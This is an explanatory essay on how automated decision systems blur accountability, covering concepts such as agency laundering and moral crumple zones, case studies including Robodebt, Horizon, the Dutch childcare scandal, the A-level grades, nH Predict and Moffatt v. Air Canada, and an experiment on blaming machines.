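This reply works better for elevators than for the welfare agency. The director decided to accept the risk of false accusations, and the claimants had little say. From the 5% error rate, she can work out that the system will flag about 4,950 honest people, though not which ones. If she knows this and goes ahead, she cannot say that the accusations were beyond her control.

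Another of Matthias's examples, a system for diagnosing lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, has the same weakness. Its designers accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. Matthias argues that nobody can justly hold the programmer responsible for the false alarms if the system's limits are known beforehand. But the designers made that choice knowingly, so they are responsible for it, though they do not deserve blame if the choice was a good one.

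A real gap is still possible if the agency tested the system carefully, watched it closely, and could not have expected the change. It would be short-lived, because somebody would soon notice the thousands of new appeals. It would also be a gap only in blame, since the agency could still explain what happened, restore the payments and compensate people. Matthias notes that society already uses taxes and insurance to spread the costs of accidents that are nobody's fault.

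He has since described the problem in more political terms. The Irish Times (2023) reports his view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. This is a different complaint, about people who have plenty of control but whom nobody holds responsible.

### Accountability sinks

Suppose the director chose the threshold and knows the error rate, but appeals now go to a call center instead of to her, and the staff there can only run the same check again. This is an accountability sink by the test that A Working Library quotes from Dan Davies's book, because the claimants' complaints can no longer change how the system operates.

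If the director read every appeal and rejected them all, she would be treating people badly, but this would not be a sink, because the objections would have reached someone with the power to act on them. A sink can also be partial. If a fifth of the 4,950 honest claimants appeal and a tribunal restores their payments without telling the director why, the tribunal helps 990 people, but the other 3,960 still go without payments, and the system will make the same mistakes next month.

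Davies writes in *the plurality of accountability (sinks)* that managers create some accountability sinks to protect themselves, but that others result from an organization's size, because people can't relate to a large system the way they can to a person. A director with 100,000 claimants could not talk to them all even if she wanted to.

Some accountability sinks are useful. If front-desk staff have no power to restore a payment, nobody gains anything by bribing or threatening them, and they cannot favor their friends. A judge whom angry voters cannot remove is similarly protected. A sink becomes harmful when people have no other way to reach someone who can correct a mistake.

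Davies also doubts that there is always one right answer about who is to blame. His example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. One explanation is that people at the contractor Morton Thiokol ignored warnings about rubber seals in cold weather. Others are that the contractor and NASA communicated badly, that NASA had become too willing to launch, or that competition for funding had pushed NASA to keep to a schedule. All of these can be true, and investigators may pick the level of explanation that leads to the person they want to blame.

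### Mathwashing

Mathwashing is presenting a choice as a neutral calculation. In *Handwashing and mathwashing*, Rycroft-Smith and Macey (2020) describe it as appealing to mathematical authority to justify a course of action or make an argument more credible. Writing about COVID-19 models, they insist that responsibility stays with the people who act on a model. According to a definition quoted in the blog post *always beware of mathwashing* (2020), organizations can also hide behind the supposed neutrality of algorithms to avoid responsibility.

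The agency can use data to calculate how many cheats and honest people each threshold would flag, but somebody has to decide which trade-off is acceptable, even though the director might say that the data determined the threshold. Suppose a higher threshold would catch 70% of cheats and wrongly flag 1% of honest claimants, or 700 cheats and 990 honest people. The agency's actual threshold catches 200 more cheats but accuses 3,960 more honest people, about 20 for each additional cheat.

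Cathy O'Neil (2025) makes a similar point about algorithms in general. She calls an algorithm "an opinion embedded in math", because building one requires past data and a definition of success. The policy team defined success as catching 90% of cheats and did not mention honest people in that definition.

People can mathwash sincerely. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), a set of lectures, says that mathematicians often design systems specifically to remove human subjectivity and make decisions impartial, and explains why this does not make the decisions impartial. The director may believe that the threshold came from the data. Claimants still lose the chance to argue about it, because people who think a number is simply correct have no reason to ask who picked it.

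### Agency laundering

Now suppose that the director chose the threshold, knew it would lead to 4,950 false accusations, and tells reporters that an objective system found irregularities in these people's claims. This is agency laundering. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, compare it to money laundering, in which criminals hide where their money came from by mixing it with honest income. They give five conditions, all of which must hold:

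1. Someone is morally responsible for a certain area.
2. That person or organization gives something else, such as a committee or a computer system, a part in causing what happens there.
3. They suggest that it has some morally relevant quality, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. In doing so, they obscure how much they caused themselves.
5. As a result, they fail to account properly for what happened.

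The director meets all five. If the developer's salesperson calls the software neutral, that may be mathwashing, but it isn't agency laundering, because the salesperson isn't responsible for anyone's benefits.

The fifth condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. Rubel and colleagues imagine a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it. The chair engages in laundering by giving the decision to a committee that is sure to abolish the subject, to avoid a fight, and then telling angry colleagues that the committee decided. Another chair also expects a committee to abolish the subject, but appoints it because they believe departments should govern themselves. This second chair has only the appointment to explain, and can explain it honestly.

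Two practices at the ride-hailing company Uber show the same contrast. Its app reminded drivers when they were close to an earnings goal, such as $50, which encouraged them to keep driving. Rubel and colleagues do not count the reminders as laundering, because Uber's role was obvious and a spokesperson openly described their purpose. The app also told drivers when to expect higher "surge" fares. If enough drivers responded, the shortage of drivers and the higher fares both ended. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said of surge pricing that "the market is setting the price". But Uber had designed the pricing and sent drivers the prediction, so Rubel and colleagues conclude that Uber was laundering its agency.

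They reach the same conclusion about schools in Houston, which used a statistical model called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The district defended the model as a reliable measure of students' progress. Even if it was, that did not justify the dismissals, because a student's progress is different from a teacher's contribution to it. The American Statistical Association said in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on students' test scores. Teachers also could not check their EVAAS scores in practice, because recalculating one meant recalculating all of them. The district told teachers they were losing their jobs for being ineffective, which the EVAAS scores could not establish.

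Rubel and colleagues use a Wisconsin criminal case as their example of a public body avoiding laundering. A judge sentenced a man named Loomis after seeing his score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge also cited conduct that Loomis had admitted and his behavior under earlier supervision. The state's supreme court accepted this use of the score because it had not determined the outcome. The court said that judges must have reasons for a sentence besides the score, may not use scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must see written warnings about the scores' limits. Rubel and colleagues think these rules keep responsibility with the judge.

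This depends on judges knowing and reporting their real reasons. Rubel and colleagues admit that the Loomis judge might have been influenced by the score and found other reasons afterward. In that case, they say, he would have hidden the program's role instead of his own. That may not be laundering by their definition, but the defendant would still get a false explanation.

Rubel and colleagues' hardest case is Facebook. In 2017 the news organization ProPublica found that advertisers could target people who had described themselves as "Jew hater" on their profiles, and that the site's software suggested ways to enlarge the audience. Facebook explained that algorithms had created the categories, said it had never intended this use, and promised to fix the problem. Rubel and colleagues call this laundering because Facebook did not account for its decision to run the system with so little supervision.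 However, a company that truthfully explains a failure and agrees to correct it has given at least part of an account, and their definition does not specify how complete an account has to be.

Rubel and colleagues also warn that companies can misuse the idea of a responsibility gap. They adapt one of Matthias's examples, a robot toy that learns to move faster and injures a child. If the manufacturer had sold the toy without fully testing it, and then said nobody could have predicted what it would learn, it would be laundering its agency, because it chose to sell an unpredictable object for use around small children.

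Laundering is probably deliberate in most of these examples, but Rubel and colleagues leave open whether it has to be. They say their definition seems to allow for people who do it by accident.

### Moral crumple zones

In the last version, a caseworker has to confirm each flag before payments stop. The director set the threshold and knows that about 85% of flagged claimants are innocent. The caseworker has heard only that the system is 95% accurate, so she confirms nearly every flag, and she might have done so even with enough time to check. When newspapers discover the false accusations, the agency blames her for not using her judgment.

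In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and often the people who designed or managed it. Elish says this can happen "accidentally or intentionally".

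The operators in her examples did make mistakes. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose repair set off the accident. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error.

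In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots reacted wrongly and the plane crashed, killing 228 people. American news coverage focused on their confusion. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, which gave them little practice at flying by hand.

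Elish thinks this is more than ordinary scapegoating, because the rules for a system can make the human the only part that can fail. Under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then can't cope, the autopilot has still met the standard. The agency's software can likewise meet its target of catching 90% of cheats while the caseworker makes thousands of mistakes.

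Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong. By the time the public heard about the problem, investigators had spent months on it and had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish concludes that crumple zones are more likely right after a well-publicized accident, when the operator is visible and the investigation has barely started.

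The fatal crash of a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018 fits this pattern. Soon afterward, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognize the pedestrian correctly. The car's built-in automatic braking was also disabled while Uber's software was driving.

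### Who escapes and who suffers

| Concept | What changes at the agency | Who escapes | Who suffers besides the honest claimants | Does it require intent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Several offices settle the threshold between them | Each contributor, at least in part | Anyone the agency unfairly singles out | No |
| Responsibility gap | The system changes in a way nobody could predict | Nobody, if the gap is real | Taxpayers, if they cover the cost | No |
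| Accountability sink | Appeals stop reaching the director | Whoever could change the decision | Staff who face angry claimants | No |
| Mathwashing | The director presents the threshold as a calculation | Whoever chose the goal and the trade-off | Voters who might have objected | No |
| Agency laundering | The director hides her choice behind the system | The director | Everyone to whom she owes an explanation | Probably not |
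| Moral crumple zone | The caseworker takes the blame | The developer and the director | The caseworker | No |

Several of these concepts can apply at once. The director could present her threshold as pure mathematics, send appeals to a call center, and blame the caseworker when the case becomes public. Rubel and colleagues note that a human reviewer can be used for laundering just as a computer can, so the caseworker may be part of the director's excuse from the beginning.

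Trying to remove an accountability sink can create a moral crumple zone. For example, the agency might print an employee's name and phone number on every letter. This helps claimants if the employee can restore payments and get the threshold changed. If she can do neither, the agency has only given them someone to blame for decisions she can't change.

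## Cases in which officials or companies blamed a system

Official inquiries, court rulings and lawsuits describe six well-known cases that people cite when they say machines let leaders escape blame. Someone in authority plainly blamed the machine in only two of them. In the three most harmful cases, officials insisted that the system was right and blamed the people it had flagged.

| Case | The system | Who got the blame first | How long before those in charge gave way |
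|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | A formula that averaged people's income | Welfare recipients | About four years |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | A strict repayment rule and a risk score | Parents | About five years for one large group |
| Horizon, UK | Accounting software | People who ran post office branches | About 20 years |
| A-level grades, England | A statistical formula | The exam regulator and the algorithm | Four days |
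| nH Predict, US | A prediction of how long a patient needs care | Nobody, since the insurer defends its decisions | It contests the lawsuit |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | A chatbot | The customer and the chatbot | 15 months, when a tribunal ruled |

### Robodebt

Robodebt was a program that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office often knew only what an employer had paid over a year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), the program divided a year's pay equally among the fortnights and compared each share with what the person had reported. If the share was higher, the department demanded money back unless the person could prove that they had not under-reported their income.

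Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000, then lost her job, claimed benefits and correctly reported no income. The program would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight (26,000 ÷ 26), including the 13 fortnights when she was unemployed. It would count that A$13,000 as unreported income and bill her for benefits she had been entitled to.

Before Robodebt, the department also compared tax and benefit records, but staff reviewed only about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, about 14 times as many for each year of records. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the program in 2023. Its overview, reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*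 (2023), explains that staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In early trials, only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to bill 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

Employees of the department devised the program. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be lawful. A memo to ministers in February 2015 said the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, approved further work on the plan. The version that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was needed. The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over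 five years.

When newspapers ran many stories about false debts in early 2017, the government attacked the people who complained. Ministers said they were recovering taxpayers' money from the undeserving, but lower-level staff sometimes blamed the computer. In testimony reproduced by barnoldlaw (2022), a person who questioned debt-collection calls recalls being told that the computer was making them and that they "can't be overridden".

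Australia's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry into Robodebt in January 2017. Social Services officials gave the Ombudsman a misleading explanation of the 2014 legal advice, and the Ombudsman's April 2017 report concluded that the program followed the rules. Ministers then cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. A tribunal repeatedly ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt, but the department corrected only those individual cases and continued the program.

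Two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, told the government that averaging could not prove a debt without further evidence. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and canceled A$1.75 billion of debts.

Compensation for the harm itself took longer. A first settlement paid about A$112 million in 2022. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in June 2026, with fixed payments due between October 2026 and March 2027. People who asked for an individual assessment will start to receive money in mid-2028, 13 years after the first trials. About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action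 settlement approved* (2026), or an average of A$3,800 each.

The officials faced much lighter consequences. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 of them had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Kathryn Campbell, who had run the Department of Human Services, committed 12 of these breaches. Among other things, the commission found that she restarted averaging in August 2017 when she knew, or should have known, that the debts might be wrong. Her successor, Renée Leon, committed 13. The commission could not punish either because both had left their posts. It recommended reprimands, fines or demotions for the four officials still in the public service.

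The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and found in March 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services had led Social Services officials to believe that the plan would not use averaging, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had misled the Ombudsman. The public learned what the two had done, but the commission did not refer either for prosecution because the law bars criminal courts from using what they admitted to its investigators.

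The commission cleared Campbell, Morrison and two others of corruption. It reasoned that Morrison had 51 proposals in that budget submission alone and was entitled to trust his officials' assurance that the law did not need to change. The Shepparton News reports that Morrison welcomed the findings and insisted department officials were to blame.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority checks afterward whether they were entitled to it. For years, parents who could not prove they had paid their own share of the childcare bill had to return the whole year's benefit. A family that had received €10,000 could owe all of it because a €500 receipt was missing.

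The authority also introduced a risk model in 2013. The model was trained on past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. It scored each new application and sent the highest-scoring ones to an employee for review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the employee was not told why a score was high. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that using citizenship this way was discriminatory.

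Officials did much of the damage without the model. In 2014 they stopped payments to hundreds of families who used a childcare agency in Eindhoven that they suspected of fraud. The all-or-nothing repayment rule was the tax authority's reading of a law that parliament had passed, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019.

In 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the authority and now the minister responsible for the compensation, advised that it had treated the Eindhoven parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice.

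The tax authority treated the parents as fraudsters, and few officials blamed the software. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed. Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his cabinet resigned the next month, but Rutte won the election that March and stayed in office. Prosecutors declined to charge the tax authority, partly because Dutch law gives the state immunity. The data protection authority, also a public body, fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

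By March 2026, 69,000 people had applied for compensation and the government had recognized more than 43,000 as victims. They had received over €40,000 each on average, according to the Dutch government's web page *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (Rijksoverheid, 2026). About 19,000 had asked for more because they had also lost things such as a home or a job, but only 3,300 had received it. One committee would have needed another 15 years to reach all 9,000 parents waiting for it, so the government asked those parents to switch to a faster route.

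The compensation system has itself become hard to hold to account. Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* reports that in June 2026 the highest administrative court found that decisions on parents' actual losses had completely stalled. The benefits agency was ignoring court deadlines on a large scale, and heavy penalties had not made it faster, so the court stopped imposing them. A lower court refused to follow and still imposes penalties of €50 a day, up to €15,000, because parents would otherwise have no way to enforce a ruling. In September Palmen told parliament that one foundation was settling about 300 claims a month but needed to settle at least 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

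### Horizon

Britain's state-owned Post Office relies on self-employed "subpostmasters" to run most of its branches. In 1999 it began giving them Horizon, accounting software from a subsidiary of the Japanese technology firm Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office usually made the subpostmaster pay the difference. It dismissed many who couldn't, and others were prosecuted for theft or false accounting, often by the Post Office itself.

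Bugs in Horizon created some of these shortfalls. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, called the helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000, followed the instructions, and watched it double. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop a charge of theft.

The Post Office blamed the subpostmasters and told several of them that nobody else was having trouble. From 2000, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, which made subpostmasters easier to convict. They had little chance of finding such evidence because Fujitsu held the technical records.

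Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports its finding that several senior people at the Post Office knew the original version of Horizon, in use until 2010, could make errors. Fujitsu's employees knew about the bugs too. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports Williams's conclusion that managers at both organizations "maintained a fiction" that the software's figures were accurate.

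About 1,000 people were convicted in the British Post Office scandal, and some 236 went to prison. Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, thought there was a real possibility that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, had contributed to 13 suicides.

In 2019 the Post Office agreed to pay £58 million to 555 subpostmasters who had sued it, though most of the money went on legal fees. A High Court judge ruled a few days later that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls. But most of the convictions stood until 2024, when a television drama about the case caused such anger that Parliament passed a law to overturn them. The government had identified 611 convictions quashed under that law by 2026, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026). Three compensation schemes had paid about £1.44 billion by the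 end of January, and 2,434 people had not yet been paid in full.

Fujitsu has admitted a "moral obligation" to contribute to the cost but has paid nothing. In June 2026 a committee of MPs urged it to make an interim payment immediately (Morning Star, *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*). Paula Vennells, the Post Office's former chief executive, lost a state honor.

Police investigating the Post Office scandal have interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution and aim to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. They warn that this could take up to five years longer unless their team roughly doubles in size.

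### England's A-level grades

British universities admit students largely by their A-levels, exams usually taken at 18. When the government canceled the 2020 exams because of COVID-19, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, instructed the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the spread of grades similar to that of earlier years. Ofqual had a reason to want this too, because the grades teachers proposed would have raised the share of As and A*s (the top grade) from about 25% to 38%.

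Teachers ranked their students in each subject, and Ofqual's formula predicted how many of each grade the school would get. It based this on the school's results over the previous three years, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. Ofqual then assigned the grades in rank order. If the formula allowed a biology class two As, the student ranked third got a B, however good her work was.

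This method was unreliable for small classes, so Ofqual relied partly or entirely on teachers' more generous grades for them. Private schools benefited more because they had more small classes.

Williamson and Ofqual had warnings before England's results came out on August 13. A parliamentary committee had raised concerns in July about the effect on disadvantaged students, and Scotland had abandoned a similar system on August 11. The formula lowered 39% of the grades that teachers in England had proposed. Students protested, and on August 17 the government let them keep the teacher's grade if it was higher.

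Williamson apologized but suggested that Ofqual had given him false reassurance. Nine days after the reversal, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told schoolchildren that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The word "mutant" was misleading, because Ofqual had designed the formula to carry out Williamson's instruction.

Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned, and Johnson removed the education department's top civil servant. Williamson kept his job for another year and received a knighthood in 2022. Students got better grades but no financial compensation, and some had already lost a place on the course they wanted.

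### nH Predict

In the United States, many older people get their public health insurance through a private company such as UnitedHealth. Some need weeks of nursing home care after leaving the hospital. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, developed a tool called nH Predict that estimates when these patients will be discharged from the nursing home. It compares a patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities with the records of about six million earlier patients.

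The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth stopped paying after 19 days of therapy although his doctors thought he needed more, and that his family then spent more than $10,000 a month on his care. It also alleges that the company pressed employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted. If that is true, the employees had very little power to depart from the prediction.

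UnitedHealth's defense that people made the coverage decisions could leave those employees in a moral crumple zone, where they take the blame for a system's failures. The company has a legal reason to say this, because its insurance documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would decide. In February 2025, a federal judge let the families pursue a claim that UnitedHealth had broken that promise, but dismissed several other claims and did not rule on whether the allegations were true. Patients of Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, have brought a similar lawsuit.

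A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance arm had refused 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The timing fits the families' claim that nH Predict caused the refusals, but the company also changed other parts of its review process in those years, so the increase does not prove that claim.

The lawsuit's most quoted figure is that patients win more than 90% of their appeals. The families also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, which would be two appeals for every 1,000 refusals. The results of those two appeals are very weak evidence about the other 998 refusals, so the figure does not mean that the tool is wrong 90% of the time.

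### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but linked to a page that said Air Canada did not give the reduction after a trip. Moffatt flew to Toronto and back and applied for the money. An employee eventually admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading, but the airline refused to pay and offered him a C$200 coupon.

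Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. Air Canada argued that he should have followed the link, and that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are Rivers's interpretation of the airline's broader and equally weak argument, though many news reports attributed the idea to the airline.

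Rivers ruled in February 2024 that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had been negligent. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. No executive had to explain anything, and the airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked.

### Who hid and who believed

The Robodebt investigations found some officials who trusted a bad system and some who hid behind it. Both can do as much damage, but only the second group fits the claim that elites use AI to avoid accountability. Two of the employees who designed Robodebt, Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, honestly believed that it was lawful, and both the royal commission and the National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted this. Staff had long averaged people's income as a last resort, and Ryman and Britton saw no difference in principle when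 a computer did it.

They overlooked that officers used to look for payslips and contact employers before resorting to an average. The program used the average whenever somebody failed to reply, so averaging became the normal method.

Withnell and Wilson deceived people by hiding the system, because they wanted other officials to think that nothing important had changed. This is almost the opposite of blaming the computer. The anti-corruption commission attributed Withnell's conduct mainly to a rushed timetable, pressure from a superior and his branch's ignorance of welfare law. The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the lack of a legal basis, in a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). She also described public servants going to great lengths to please ministers who wanted savings.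 Neither investigation concluded that anyone had automated the work to escape blame for it.

Post Office managers seem to have trusted Horizon at first and later concealed its faults. In 1999 a manager could reasonably have assumed that an expensive new national system would calculate correctly. That became much harder to believe as hundreds of previously honest people appeared to start stealing. Williams found that some managers knew about the bugs, so they could not have believed it. They had a strong reason to keep quiet, because admitting that Horizon was unreliable would have cast doubt on every conviction that depended on it.

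Dutch officials mostly seem to have believed they were catching cheats. Ofqual also believed in its formula, and on the day the results came out it published a 319-page report on how the formula worked, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide. Johnson's remark two weeks later fits agency laundering better, since he left out Williamson's instruction. Even so, he was looking for an excuse after the failure, and nobody has produced evidence that the government chose a formula in order to have one. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot also came after the failure, and nobody has produced evidence that the airline chose a chatbot in order to have an excuse.

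There is much stronger evidence that these systems reduce accountability in effect, whether or not their designers intend it. During Robodebt, a person with a false debt had no phone number for the division that had raised it, received no explanation of how the department had calculated it, and could win at the tribunal without changing anything for anyone else. This made the scheme an accountability sink. There is also support for the claim that bureaucracy already let people in power avoid accountability before AI. Morrison successfully argued that a busy minister must be able to rely on officials, a defense ministers could use long before there were computers.

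### Arithmetic and accounting software

Several of these systems were not AI in any useful sense. Robodebt's central step was simple division, Horizon was accounting software, and a clerk could have applied by hand the rule that ruined many Dutch families. The A-level formula was more complicated, but people designed each step. Only the Dutch risk model and nH Predict made predictions by learning from past cases, though it is not publicly known what kind of chatbot Air Canada used.

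In a press release titled *ROBODEBT NEEDED MORE AI, NOT LESS* (Centre for Augmented Reasoning, 2023), AI researcher Anton van den Hengel said that Robodebt involved no AI, only human decisions that automation applied on a large scale. He directed an AI research center and had an interest in defending the technology, but he was right about how Robodebt worked. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) treats the case as a warning about automated decisions in general, and recommends a stronger culture of ethics and better systems for accountability. These views are compatible, because a decision made entirely by people can do far more harm when a computer repeats it 100,000 times.

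The cases are weak evidence that AI's complexity protects leaders, because a leader can get the same protection from a spreadsheet. Anyone with a year of payslips could have shown that a debt calculated by Robodebt was wrong. The program lasted because the letters explained so little, people had to prove they didn't owe the money, and officials kept legal advice from those checking it.

Learned models may still make the problem worse. Lokken's family could see that UnitedHealth had stopped paying, but could not tell from his medical records what nH Predict had predicted or how much the prediction had mattered. It took four years to stop a program that divided annual income by 26, so it is reasonable to worry that exposing a model whose mistakes nobody can check by hand could take longer, although these cases do not test that.

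### Scandals that never reach an inquiry

These six cases are an unrepresentative sample, since people know about them because somebody eventually forced an institution to explain what happened. A program that wrongly took small sums from people who never complained would not lead to an inquiry report, and neither would one that worked well. The cases can therefore illustrate how officials and companies shift blame, but they can't be used to estimate how often automation leads them to evade responsibility.

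Some of these cases nearly stayed hidden. The tribunal did not publish decisions at the level where it ruled against Robodebt, so the department could ignore them more easily. When a woman brought the first Federal Court case, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. The government gave way only after it had asked the Solicitor-General for advice and a second case was under way.

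Many victims never come forward, even after a scandal becomes well known. The Justice Gap reports that 174 people have not answered letters from the UK's Ministry of Justice about whether to quash their convictions. A lawyer for the victims thinks many cannot face the letters because of trauma, fear and mistrust.

In November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, criticized a tool that the government uses to decide how much home care older people receive. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* reports the group's warning that the tool often underestimates what people need, and that the employees who assess them are not allowed to correct its results. Nobody has held an inquiry into the tool. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a legal framework for automated decisions, with a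 clear way to seek review and published algorithms that experts could examine. More than three years later, Australia has no such law, although a member of parliament introduced a bill in September.

Accountability was also limited in the cases that did reach an inquiry. Taxpayers have paid for nearly all of the compensation, and nobody has yet gone to prison for relying on the Horizon figures that put hundreds of subpostmasters in prison.

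### When automation makes wrongdoing easier to prove

Robodebt also shows how automation can help prove that a government broke the law. When staff averaged people's income by hand, the practice was so obscure that four Social Services officials told the royal commission they had not known about it. Each case depended on what one officer had looked for and failed to find, so a ruling about one debt might not have applied to the next.

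The program treated everyone in the same way and kept a record of it, so the department could count how many people it had billed using averaged income. Once the Solicitor-General had advised that averaged income could not prove a debt on its own, the same reasoning applied to all of them, and the government could refund about 381,000 people without a separate hearing for each. However, the department could not have sent out so many false debts without automation.

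Outsiders found the unfairness in the A-level grades even faster. Ofqual's own figures showed that the share of As and A*s rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and 2 points at comprehensives, the ordinary state schools. If thousands of examiners had each favoured private schools slightly, proving it would have taken much more work.

Moffatt won partly because he had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. He had also spoken to an Air Canada employee on the phone about the fare. If the wrong advice had come from the employee instead of the chatbot, his only evidence would have been his memory of the call.

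Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in Horizon, which became important evidence for the subpostmasters at the trial in 2019. But the Post Office had at first resisted handing it over, and by the time of the trial some of the people it had prosecuted had been living with a conviction for more than 15 years.

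## Experiments on whether blaming the machine works

Boris Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm" for the A-level grades, but nobody could measure how much anger this spared the government, because there was no comparable case in which officials had lowered the same grades by hand. Experiments can provide that kind of comparison, as they did for perceptions of fairness.

The claim that leaders use AI to escape blame raises three questions: whether people blame a decision-maker less when a machine is involved, whether decision-makers expect this, and whether they hand decisions to machines for that reason.

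### When a delegate fails

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (*Hiding Behind Machines*, 2022) tested the first question with real money. In 2019 they gave 149 people at a German university five minutes to solve ten picture puzzles. Each person then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. The delegate was another participant for 76 of them and an algorithm for the other 73. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. A computer picked one of the ten puzzles at random, and if the answer that counted was wrong, a third person missed out on a bonus.

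That third person could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, with 10 units worth €1. They had to name an amount for each possible case before learning which one had happened.

| Average change in the decision-maker's pay | Relied on own work | Delegated | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, human delegate available | +20.28 | +20.94 | 0.720 |
| Success, machine available | +23.78 | +27.00 | 0.106 |
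| Failure, human delegate available | +7.29 | +8.26 | 0.559 |
| Failure, machine available | +8.53 | +12.96 | 0.041 |

The p-value is the chance of getting a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Only the last gap meets that threshold. People whose machine failed got 12.96 units, about 44 cents more than the 8.53 units for people who failed by themselves. On average, people rewarded even those who failed, so using a machine mostly led to a larger reward rather than helping them avoid punishment.

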